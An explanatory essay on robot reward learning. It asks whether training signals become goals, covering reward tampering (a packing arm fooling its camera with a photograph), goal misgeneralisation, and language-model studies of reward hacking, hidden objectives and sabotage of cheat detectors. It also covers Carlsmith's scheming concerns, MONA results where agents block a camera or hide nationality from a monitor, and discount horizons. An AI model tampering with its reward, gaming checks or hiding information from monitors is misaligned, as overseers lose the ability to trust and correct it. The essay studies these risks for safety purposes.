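A rough calculation from these averages implies that the remaining failures, 68.7% of attempts, scored about 0.18 on average. If every attempt earned the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%, while the other failures would fall to 47%. For wrong-drawer failures to become more common, the judge only has to score them above the clumsy failures that make up most of the policy's attempts, not above successes.

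Those clumsy failures also made the judge, Robometer, look accurate. Its ROC-AUC was 0.85 for telling successes from failures of all kinds, but only 0.54 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. A developer who checked overall accuracy and then saw the success rate rise during training would not have noticed that Robometer could barely detect wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues applied the formula to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

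The researchers also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place and redraws the images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the drawer appears closed in the new images. In the arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, this reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

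A camera over a real packing station can't redraw a scene in this way. But before training, people can still watch a sample of the policy's attempts, mark the wrong-object failures and see whether the judge scores them above the attempts they would replace. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If a packing robot kept learning from such a judge, people would need to repeat the check as its policy and products changed, because the result depends on which mistakes the current policy makes.

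## Is the training signal a goal that the robot itself pursues?

Suppose the packing arm has been trained with a reward for each flat lid the camera detects. If somebody left a photograph of a closed carton within reach, the arm could hold it up to the camera and earn the reward without closing anything. If the camera's cable came loose, closing a carton would earn nothing. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses choices of this kind to define a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. An arm that always picked the photograph would fit the definition. If the arm kept closing cartons while the camera was disconnected, it might be steering toward closed cartons or just repeating movements that training had made likely.

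If a standing training signal were literally the arm's persistent goal, we would expect the arm to pick the photograph. A weaker claim, which needs separate evidence, is that training leaves the arm with some lasting goal that may differ from the signal.

### How a reward changes a policy

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules, changes the weights after a movement by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(A | o)

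Here R is the reward, α is the size of the learning step, and π(A | o) is the probability the policy assigned to movement A after observing o. The last term, ∇ log π(A | o), is the direction of weight change that makes A more likely.

Take a version of the packer with a single weight, which only decides whether to press a lid or leave it alone. It presses with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

After a press, the last term of the rule works out as 1 − p. With α = 1 and θ = 0, the arm presses half of the time. One rewarded press raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62, and a second raises them to 0.88 and 0.71. The reward caused both changes, but R doesn't appear in the formula for p. When the next lid arrives, the arm neither consults the reward nor predicts it. If the camera now goes dead, R is 0 and so is every later update, and the arm keeps pressing 71% of the time for as long as it runs. (Many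 practical rules first subtract the expected reward from R. Under such a rule, the missing rewards would gradually weaken the habit, unless somebody had frozen the weights.)

Turner makes the same point about large networks. A later note limits his essay to methods of this family, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. He argues that a routine that aims at reward can grow stronger only if it already exists and helps choose actions. He sees no more reason for an untrained policy to start out choosing actions because "this will earn reward" than because "this will make the wall blue" in a room with blue walls.

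The packer may never find the photograph. Theorems guarantee that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the arm never holds up the photograph, no update can strengthen the habit of doing so. But if it did so by accident, the ordinary update rule would make the movement more likely, even if the arm understood nothing about cameras. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the reward button away from a system until it can model what pressing the button would do to it. That is harder to arrange for a robot that explores at work for years than for one that trains for a week under observation.

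Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so must select for policies that seek it. He replies that selection acts equally on everything that goes along with reward. If flat lids and high scores always coincide, a policy that steers toward flat lids does just as well as one that steers toward scores. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who pursue that above all else. This rebuts the claim that training must produce reward-seeking, but it still could. Turner's view that this is unlikely relies on a further idea, which he says he holds weakly, that a system learns routines for the task before it learns any for reward, and that the earlier ones remain dominant.

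Turner also mentions a consideration against his view. When training covers many tasks, a routine for finding trash helps with only one of them, while a routine for finding out what earns reward could help with all of them. His view is therefore harder to defend for a general-purpose robot model that practises hundreds of tasks by reinforcement learning than for a robot arm that only packs.

### The robot and the system that trains it

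Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing the developers, the training system and the trained agent, which the phrase "reinforcement learning agent" conflates. The training system runs copies of the agent, records the results and computes improved controllers. It receives no benefit when the agent earns a reward, because running the agent only uses resources. Developers keep or discard the training system depending on whether they approve of what it produces.

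On this view, a reward is information for the training system and has no built-in value for the agent. Drexler's example is a DeepMind project that trained agents on several Atari games. The games' scores were on unrelated scales, so the researchers couldn't add them up as amounts of value and had to keep adjusting them to give useful updates. Likewise, an engineer who multiplies the packer's reward for envelopes by ten may be balancing the size of the updates without judging whether envelopes matter more than cartons.

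When robots pool their experience, it is even harder to say whose reward it is. One arm's policy can improve because an arm in another building tried something that failed. Some fleets also keep the network that predicts reward on a central computer rather than on the working robots.

Drexler's distinction shows where the reward is used, but a training system with no goals could still produce an agent that has them. He doesn't claim that the separation guarantees safety. He imagines a reinforcement learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of moving money into certain accounts, which might bet against a company and then crash a power grid. He also says the levels can collapse into each other. A robot that updates its own weights while it works has collapsed them to some extent, because nobody inspects the new policy before it acts. But the update rule and the policy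 are still separate pieces of code, and the one-weight packer would still have had no goal involving the camera if it had run REINFORCE on board.

### The case for expecting reward-seeking

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue the opposite for very capable learners in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a program passes it to an agent as its reward. In an interview about the paper, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen explains that two accounts fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward may equal the number on the box, which he calls the distal model, or the number the camera reads, which he calls the proximal model.

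The agent can test which model is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by keeping a high number in front of the camera and stopping anyone from interfering. For the packer, the distal model is that flat lids earn reward, and the proximal model is that images of flat lids do. The photograph corresponds to the sheet of paper.

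Cohen told Hear This Idea that by "reward" he means an observation that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, so the argument doesn't assume that the agent likes reward. He doesn't object to saying that a program simply wants to win at chess, though he would say that it believes reward comes from winning. He thinks his wording makes it easier to ask why the program settled on that belief when others fit the same data.

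Cohen answers Turner directly in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay that defends the paper and estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe. He considers an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. Cohen concludes that a learner that is good at earning reward in general must sometimes pursue reward deliberately, and that, having found this works in new games, it would try it elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, because they have innate drives and did not get all their goals from reinforcement.

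He is right about the video games, since an agent can't master an unknown game from its score while ignoring the score. His extension to other settings is weaker, because people chase points in a game and stop when they leave the table, and a policy might also chase them only in games. Rejecting the human comparison also doesn't refute Turner's account of the update rule. For the packer, the difference between the two positions depends on whether the policy receives the reward as an input while it works, which an engineer can check. A policy of the form π(A | o, g) has no such input.

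### Six assumptions and a packing arm

Cohen's essay lists the six assumptions behind the argument. Present robots meet very few of them.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do.* A packing policy turns images into movements and doesn't have to explain where its reward came from. Present robots are nowhere near this.
2. *The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result.* A dual controller does this on a tiny scale when it gives a push to learn what pushes do. But the effect of the push is all that it is unsure about, so it has no hypothesis in which someone fools its sensor. Cohen accepts that an agent may escape this assumption if its training holds it close to human behaviour, and robot training often includes a penalty of that sort.
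3. *The agent isn't strongly biased toward the designers' account of reward.* Cohen grants that a chess program would be, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a story about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chessboard. A packing robot already deals with physical objects, and a capable one would probably know about cameras too, so the assumption suits robots better than chess programs.
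4. *Experiments that separate the two accounts are possible and cheap.* An arm can cover a lens with a bag in a few seconds, so in the physical sense robots already meet this one.
5. *If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.* An arm bolted to a bench has few actions. It can block a camera, but it can't protect the camera from a technician.
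6. *A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.* People win this contest with today's robots by pressing the stop button.

Cohen intends the argument only for systems that could take over the world if they tried. He expects human-level AI to pose that threat only by helping to build something more advanced. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that a weaker agent that tampered with its reward would look bad and get shut off, so tampering would be a poor plan. That assumes the agent can foresee the shutdown. A less capable learner might cover the lens in plain view, which would be a nuisance but easy to notice.

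The fourth assumption also depends on how many future rewards the agent counts. Suppose that the packer closes 96% of lids properly, that a photograph would score every time, and that the arm gives the proximal model an even chance of being right. If testing it costs one carton, the expected gain over the next N attempts is

0.5 × 0.04 × N − 1

which is positive only when N is above 50. (The numbers are for illustration.) An arm that cares about one carton would never run the test, and one that cares about a year's output would run it at once. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent escapes his argument for this reason.

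One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the "false" button. Enough such examples might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he would like people to investigate this.

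He also notes that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment, so his argument applies most directly to robots that learn on the job. He expects few developers to give up continual learning, because he thinks it will help greatly in making agents more capable. The argument could also apply to some robots with frozen weights. A fixed network with a memory, trained on thousands of new games and given the score as an input, could test ideas about the score within a single game. A robot of this kind could still find out what the photograph was worth.

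### Where a goal could sit in three designs

Robots with the same training signal can choose their movements in different ways, and the possible location of a goal differs accordingly.

| Design | How it chooses a movement | Where a goal could sit | What happens if the reward camera goes dead and the weights stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy | One network turns images into a movement | Somewhere in the weights, if anywhere | The arm carries on as before |
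| Search with a learned value function | A policy proposes several movements and a second network predicts how much reward each will lead to | In the second network's predictions | The arm keeps choosing whatever used to predict reward |
| Planner with an explicit goal | A world model predicts the result of each movement and a written formula scores it | In the formula, which engineers can read and edit | The arm carries on, unless the formula uses that camera |

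Turner's account fits the direct policy best. If its weights do contain a goal, the training code won't reveal it.

A value network brings the robot closer to pursuing reward, because a prediction of reward now helps choose each movement. The network predicts from what it has learned, though, and needn't receive the current reward. Suppose the policy proposes pressing the lid, leaving it alone and lifting the photograph, and the value network scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95. The arm lifts the photograph, even if no robot has ever done so and the 0.95 is a bad guess. A direct policy trained with REINFORCE can't acquire a habit from a movement it has never made, so Turner's point about exploration applies less strongly to this design. The more movements the robot compares, the more likely it is to find one that the value network overrates. Removing the value network after training turns the robot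 back into a direct policy, which may still have habits it learned from the network's scores.

A robot that uses a planner can naturally be said to have a goal, but the choice of formula matters a good deal. If the formula scores predicted camera images, a photograph of a closed carton scores as well as a real one, and Cohen's argument applies to a planner capable enough to find this option. If the world model contains only cartons, lids and joints, the planner can't plan to fool its camera, because the model doesn't include the camera. The formula may also stay in the code for years, while each plan ends when its carton is done.

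### Frozen policies with goals, and learners without them

Experiments have shown that a policy can pursue a goal competently after training has stopped, and that this goal can differ from the one its designers rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

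In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was a good strategy. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Keys had been a means to the reward, but the agent had come to pursue them in their own right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and, during training, could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe the negative rewards. An agent that sought reward would have had good reason to try something else.

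All of these agents lived in simulations, and their goals were modest. The CoinRun agent heads for the end of every level, so the tendency lasts as long as the weights do, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it acts in one level to affect what happens in the next. Whether training can produce goals that extend beyond a single episode is a separate question. Even so, freezing a policy preserves whatever goal it had when training ended.

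Learning can also continue indefinitely without producing a goal. Adaptive controllers that only correct their present errors already learn this way. A network that updated its forecast of joint wear every night would too, if nothing used the forecast to choose actions.

A third possibility is that a learner keeps changing what it pursues. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns rewards for chopping down trees, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The world never resets and the agent never stops learning. Once the agent had become good at chopping, it cleared nearly all of the trees, because until then more chopping had always brought more reward. With much more experience, it learned to leave enough trees standing. Continued learning replaced a harmful tendency that would have become permanent if learning had stopped while the agent still had it.

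### Recent evidence about reward-seeking

In the closest recent evidence from a physical robot, Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm's policy against a learned judge, and the arm then opened the wrong drawer more often. This fits Turner's account, but a policy that aimed at the judge's approval might also have opened that drawer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a language model that tries to please the reward models that score chatbots. They first trained it on invented documents about these reward models' biases, such as a tendency to give recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. So a language model can learn to pursue high scores as such. But because the researchers set out to produce this result, the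 experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated about as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The models trained with and without these instructions both earned reward for cheating but learned different things from it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward simply becomes the learner's goal.

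Both results concern language models only. Those models are trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have the routines that Turner thought an untrained policy would lack, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen them. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what such pretraining changes. Vision-language-action models often start from similarly pretrained networks and may inherit some of those concepts. Whether the concepts influence how a robot arm moves is an open question.

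The photograph test could help show whether the robot itself pursues the training signal as a goal, provided that the judge and the policy use different cameras. If they share one, an arm that steers toward flat lids might mistake the photograph for a lid and lift it. With separate cameras, engineers could place the photograph where only the judge would see it, then compare an arm trained with that judge to one trained only on demonstrations.

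## How far ahead does the training signal make a robot look?

Whether the packing robot benefits from testing its camera with a photograph depends on how many future cartons count toward its training objective. The people who write the learning rule decide this, sometimes without noticing, when they choose how to add up rewards, how steeply to discount them and what to do when an episode ends.

### Three ways to add up rewards

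Researchers call the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase the return. For an episode, the return is the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends at step T:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Nothing that happens after T appears in the sum. *Learning from Fleet Experience* has an even simpler objective, in which each attempt τ has an outcome y of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training should raise the average outcome:

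J(θ) = E[y(τ)]

This is the policy's chance of succeeding within one episode, so a robot gains nothing by it from making the next attempt easier.

For a continuing task, which has no T, the usual return multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting also favours reaching the reward sooner. We can interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. When γ is 0.99, that chance is 1%, and the expected number of remaining steps is about 100.

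The third option drops the discount and uses the reward per step over the long run:

average reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n, as n grows without limit

Here a reward next year counts as much as a reward now.

### From steps to seconds

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. A reward that many steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and the weight shrinks quickly beyond that point. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, discount factors that look similar can cover very different stretches of time. A four-minute task takes 7,200 steps at that rate.

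| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Effective horizon in time | Weight of a reward four minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.3 seconds | about 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 33 seconds | 0.0007 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 5.6 minutes | 0.49 |

With γ at 0.99, success at the end of a four-minute task is worth almost nothing at the start. An exact calculation could still distinguish that value from zero, but a learned network's errors would be much larger than the value itself. This matters for systems like *Learning while Deploying*, whose longest tasks, such as brewing tea, take three to five minutes and give a single reward of 1 if they end in success.

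The figures also depend on what counts as a step. If the designers discounted once for every group of 30 movements, the same γ of 0.99 would give an effective horizon of 100 seconds. Calculating how far ahead a robot's training reaches therefore requires the control rate as well as γ.

Even a discount factor of 0.9999 gives a horizon that is short compared with a working day. Suppose the packer could permanently double its output by spending an hour rearranging its bins, packing nothing meanwhile. An hour is 108,000 steps, and all the time after it carries only 0.002% of the total weight, so the discounted return is higher if the robot leaves the bins alone. The average reward is higher if it rearranges them. Average reward would even be higher if the robot stopped packing for a week to gain a permanent improvement of 1%, because a temporary loss doesn't affect an average over unlimited time.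 Of the three formulas, average reward gives a robot the most reason to spend time improving its workspace.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) illustrates the conflict with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two routes. The left route gives a reward of +1 immediately, and the right gives +2 after a delay. If the delay were ten seconds at 30 steps a second, the +2 would be worth 0.10 with γ at 0.99, so the agent would go left. With γ at 0.999 it would be worth 1.48, and the agent would go right. The paper points out that in a continuing task γ "actually changes the problem being solved", although many engineers treat it as a setting to tune for faster learning.

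*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) warns that most methods for learning discounted values become less stable as γ nears 1. It adds that the γ a continuing task needs depends on how the environment works, which the designers usually don't know.

A small example from *Reward Centering* (2024) helps explain why long horizons are difficult. An agent goes round a loop of three states and earns +3 on one of the moves, so its average reward is 1. With γ at 0.99, the discounted values of the states are about 101, 100 and 99. With γ at 0.999, they are about 1,001, 1,000 and 999. The useful information is the difference of 1 or 2 between states, but the constant added to every value grows tenfold. Reward centering subtracts the average reward first, which leaves values near 1, 0 and −1 whatever the discount. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement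 Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a version of this method raised the reward rate by an average of 10.76% on a set of simulated control tasks. Long horizons are still difficult, but the problem is technical and researchers are reducing it.

### Learning from an estimate of what comes next

A learner need not wait for the whole return before it updates. It can keep an estimate V(s) of the return it expects from each state s. After one movement it receives a reward r, sees the new state s′, and moves its old estimate toward

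y = r + γV(s′)

In bootstrapping, the learner uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rewards that haven't arrived yet. When the packing robot closes a lid, it raises its estimate for the moment just before. On later cartons, that higher estimate raises the estimate for the step before it, and so on back to the first grasp.

Passing reward back through 7,200 steps takes a long time, so robot systems often look up the estimate less frequently. *Learning while Deploying* builds on a method that adds up the discounted rewards over a chunk of H movements, then adds γ^H times the estimate for the state after the chunk. With an illustrative chunk length of 30 movements, a four-minute task would have 240 steps instead of 7,200. The system improved most on its longest tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to passing reward back this way.

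At a true end, there is no next state to value, so the target is just y = r. If the code treats closing a carton as a true end, training can't reward the packer for helping with the next one. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 for finishing a carton and can leave the remaining items in the bin either in order or in a heap. From past experience, the learner estimates a future return of 0.9 from the orderly bin and 0.6 from the heap. If bootstrapping continues into the next carton, with γ close to 1, the targets are about 1.9 and 1.6, and the update favours the orderly bin. If bootstrapping stops when the carton is closed, both targets are 1. The heap may well ruin the next attempt, but that loss isn't counted when the movement that caused it is updated. Rules like REINFORCE, which can use the actual sum of rewards, have the same limitation if they stop the sum when the carton is closed.

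### What a time limit means

Some episodes end only because they reach a time limit, which was one minute for the Siemens attempts. A reinforcement learning rule can treat such a limit in two ways.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the choice. If the task really does end with the clock, the target at the limit should be r alone, and the policy should receive the remaining time as an input. Without that input, the same situation seems to be worth different amounts on different occasions. If the clock is only a convenience for training, the learner should bootstrap past it:

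- at a true end, y = r
- at every other step, including a timeout, y = r + γV(s′)

Pardo and colleagues tested two ways of treating a time limit when training a simulated hopping robot. When the task really ended at the limit and the policy was given the time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but made it fall over. When training instead bootstrapped past the limit, by including an estimate of later rewards, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, even though it trained on stretches of only 200 steps.

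They also built a task closer to the packer's, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target, a new target appears, and the task continues indefinitely. Training stretches lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the policy that had bootstrapped past the 50-step limit reached far more targets than one that had treated each timeout as the end of the task.

So a short training episode does not guarantee a short horizon, and a programmer who corrects how timeouts are handled may lengthen a robot's horizon by changing one line. Lasting behaviour can also require very little foresight. In its comparisons of this kind, the study used a γ of 0.99, which at the hopper's speed is an effective horizon of about 0.7 seconds. Staying upright for the next second, over and over, was enough to keep the hopper going for two hours. A warehouse manager who sees an arm work steadily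 through a shift therefore cannot infer that its training rewarded anything on the scale of a shift.

### The incentivised episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that engineers conflate. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that someone has chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or the work on one carton. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training pushes the system to care about results. To find it, one asks which consequences of an action can change later updates to the weights.

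The length of training sets an upper limit on how far ahead the training signal can make a robot look. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January 1 to July 1, so no update can respond to anything an action causes more than six months later. The incentivised episode may be far shorter.

Consider a packer that works each day with fixed weights and receives new ones every night. A day looks like the natural episode, but the overnight code could make it something else:

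- If the code divides the day's record into cartons and cuts bootstrapping at each lid, the incentivised episode is about one carton. (Some learning rules let incentives leak across such boundaries.) The arm could receive 1,800 updates over five years without any of them rewarding it for looking past the current lid.
- If the code joins the cartons into one stream, an action gets credit for its effect on later cartons, and the discount determines how fast that credit fades. With γ at 0.9999, most of it falls within the next few minutes.
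- If engineers also run several versions of the policy for a month and keep the one with the highest output, that choice responds to effects over the whole month. Carlsmith calls this kind of selection an outer loop, and expects it often to push much more weakly than the updates themselves.

A robot that never stops learning has no fixed limit on how far ahead its training signal can make it look, because each night adds another day of possible consequences. But this rising limit is harmless if the code credits each movement with the outcome of only one carton.

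Bootstrapping fits the definition awkwardly. Carlsmith counts a consequence only if it has happened and then affected an update, and he deliberately leaves out updates that rest on predictions. The estimate V(s′) is a prediction, so a learner that bootstraps past midnight can reward the arm on Monday for leaving a bin that usually makes Tuesday easier, before Tuesday has happened. It seems safer for a robot engineer to count such estimates, because they push the policy in the same direction as the real rewards would. Carlsmith accepts that the concept is hard to define exactly. One reader of the online version called it confused, objecting that it uses a definition to settle a question about what training can do.

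The incentivised episode also limits only the direct pressure from training. Carlsmith imagines a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time, and if both goals produce the same behaviour in that time, training does not directly favour the first. If the long-term goal leads the system to give up coins now for more later, training updates work against that goal, at least until the system understands its training well enough to hide it. Carlsmith therefore suggests shorter tasks to lower the risk, but does not claim that they remove it. He is concerned with systems that can reason about their own training, and the robot studies give no evidence that a packing policy can.

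### Foresight from approval

A very short horizon would make the packer clumsy at anything that pays off late. Putting the heavy item at the bottom earns nothing until the lid closes, perhaps 20 seconds afterward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to supply that foresight from outside. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its rule is to choose the action with the highest

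r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The learning rule sets γ to 0, so no reward from a later step affects the update. If a supervisor sees the heavy item go in first and approves, that movement becomes more likely right away. The policy can then carry out a long plan, provided that each step made sense to the supervisor when it happened.

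Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to analyse the change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, later states, and the rewards from all these states count toward the action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the current action, so the incentive doesn't extend past the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, for instance by making a bad action look good to a human rater.

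The MONA paper tested its training method on three problems where cheating takes at least two steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times, such as one that used an already sorted list, and then to write code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on hidden ones.

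In the second problem, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner still conveyed it through the tone of its summaries, but the MONA learner did not.

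The third problem, Camera Dropbox, resembles the packer's photograph. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera ends it early if it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for agents with neural network policies. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

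Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and found that longer horizons made the agent block the camera more often. With a noisier overseer, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Some intermediate settings gave good work without cheating. The researchers also describe a version that counts only the next M steps, which gives designers a definite cut-off, whereas a discount never quite reaches zero.

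The approval has to be a forecast, made before the outcome is known. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its actual result as approval, the learner went back to hiding nationality in the summary. Waiting for the lid to close and then approving the packer's earlier steps would likewise restore the long horizon.

A good forecaster is hard to build, though. The Camera Dropbox agent had an overseer computed from a perfect solution. When Heath replaced that overseer with small learned classifiers, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. The trials were short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat.

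MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only a single step, and a robot's designers choose how much a step covers. If fetching the photograph and holding it up to the lens are separate steps, a sensible supervisor won't approve of the fetching. If the photograph is already in the gripper, or one step covers the whole movement, the arm can get its reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They also warn that an agent might stumble on the first half of a trick because it happens to be rewarded immediately, and then need little foresight to complete it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can usually spot cheating and correct the reward, and because the method would give up good strategies that overseers fail to appreciate.

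Approval could even encourage a long-term goal. Carlsmith considers a company that immediately rewards a system for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that actually pursues long-term profit. Similarly, if a supervisor approved of whatever would help the packing station over the coming year, a sufficiently capable robot might learn a goal that extends a year ahead, even though its learning rule optimizes reward only one step ahead.

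## How does the repeating cycle of factory work limit what is rewarded?

How much of the future counts in a robot's training depends partly on where its designers end each episode, and factory work has an obvious endpoint. Each station on a production line receives a part, does one job to it and passes it on before the next part arrives. Designers can therefore treat each cycle as a short attempt with a definite start and end and a result that somebody can check.

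Manufacturers' measures of this rhythm include cycle time and takt time. Cycle time is how long a station takes to process one unit. Takt time is the pace needed to meet demand, calculated by dividing the available working time by the number of units needed. If a warehouse needs 640 cartons closed in an eight-hour shift, the packing robot has 28,800 seconds, so the takt time is 45 seconds. Xiaomi's president told CNBC that a new car leaves the line at the company's car factory every 76 seconds (reported in Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task*). A station whose cycle time is longer than the takt time holds up the rest of the line.

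Throughput is the number of finished units per hour. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, separates it from the number of chances the robot gets:

opportunities per hour = 3600 / τ

good products per hour = 3600 × N / T

Here τ is the number of seconds between units, N the number of successes and T the seconds of observed work. An interval of 5 seconds gives 720 opportunities an hour, however many the robot misses. Average completion time can mislead in a similar way. *Mulligan* (2026) notes that it excludes the time spent on failures. Suppose the packer closes four cartons in 40 seconds each and then spends 60 seconds failing to close a fifth. Its average completion time suggests 90 cartons an hour, but its throughput is about 65.

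### The cycles that robots work to

Most published figures come from the companies that make the robots. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes 11 months in which a humanoid robot loaded sheet metal at a plant in Spartanburg. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* relays Xiaomi's results from a three-hour test. The most detailed account is *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* by Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who work for the Korean robot maker Neuromeka and put a pair of arms on the company's own electric-motor line. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* covers robots that test tablet computers. *π∗0.6*, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), describes arms that Physical Intelligence trained to assemble packaging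 boxes for a factory.

| Job | Length of one cycle | What counts as success | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal for welding (Figure) | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | All three parts sit correctly on the fixture | A person pauses or resets the robot |
| Installing nuts in a car plant (eWeek) | 76 seconds | The nut goes in correctly | Not reported |
| Soldering motor cables (Kim and colleagues) | 159 seconds | A network detects that the cable is fully in, and people later test the joints | The robot retries, or a worker repairs the joint |
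| Testing tablets (Yicai Global) | Not reported | The robot sorts the tablet correctly after the test | In one case, the robot reported the fault and changed stations, and people had to step in |
| Assembling boxes (Amin and colleagues) | At most 600 seconds | People judge that the box is folded, labelled and stacked | A person resets the scene |

Some of these numbers are targets. Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions in a shift, but it doesn't report how often the robot managed this. It does report loading over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, which is about one three-part cycle every 150 seconds. Testing or waiting for the line might explain why this is longer than 84 seconds.

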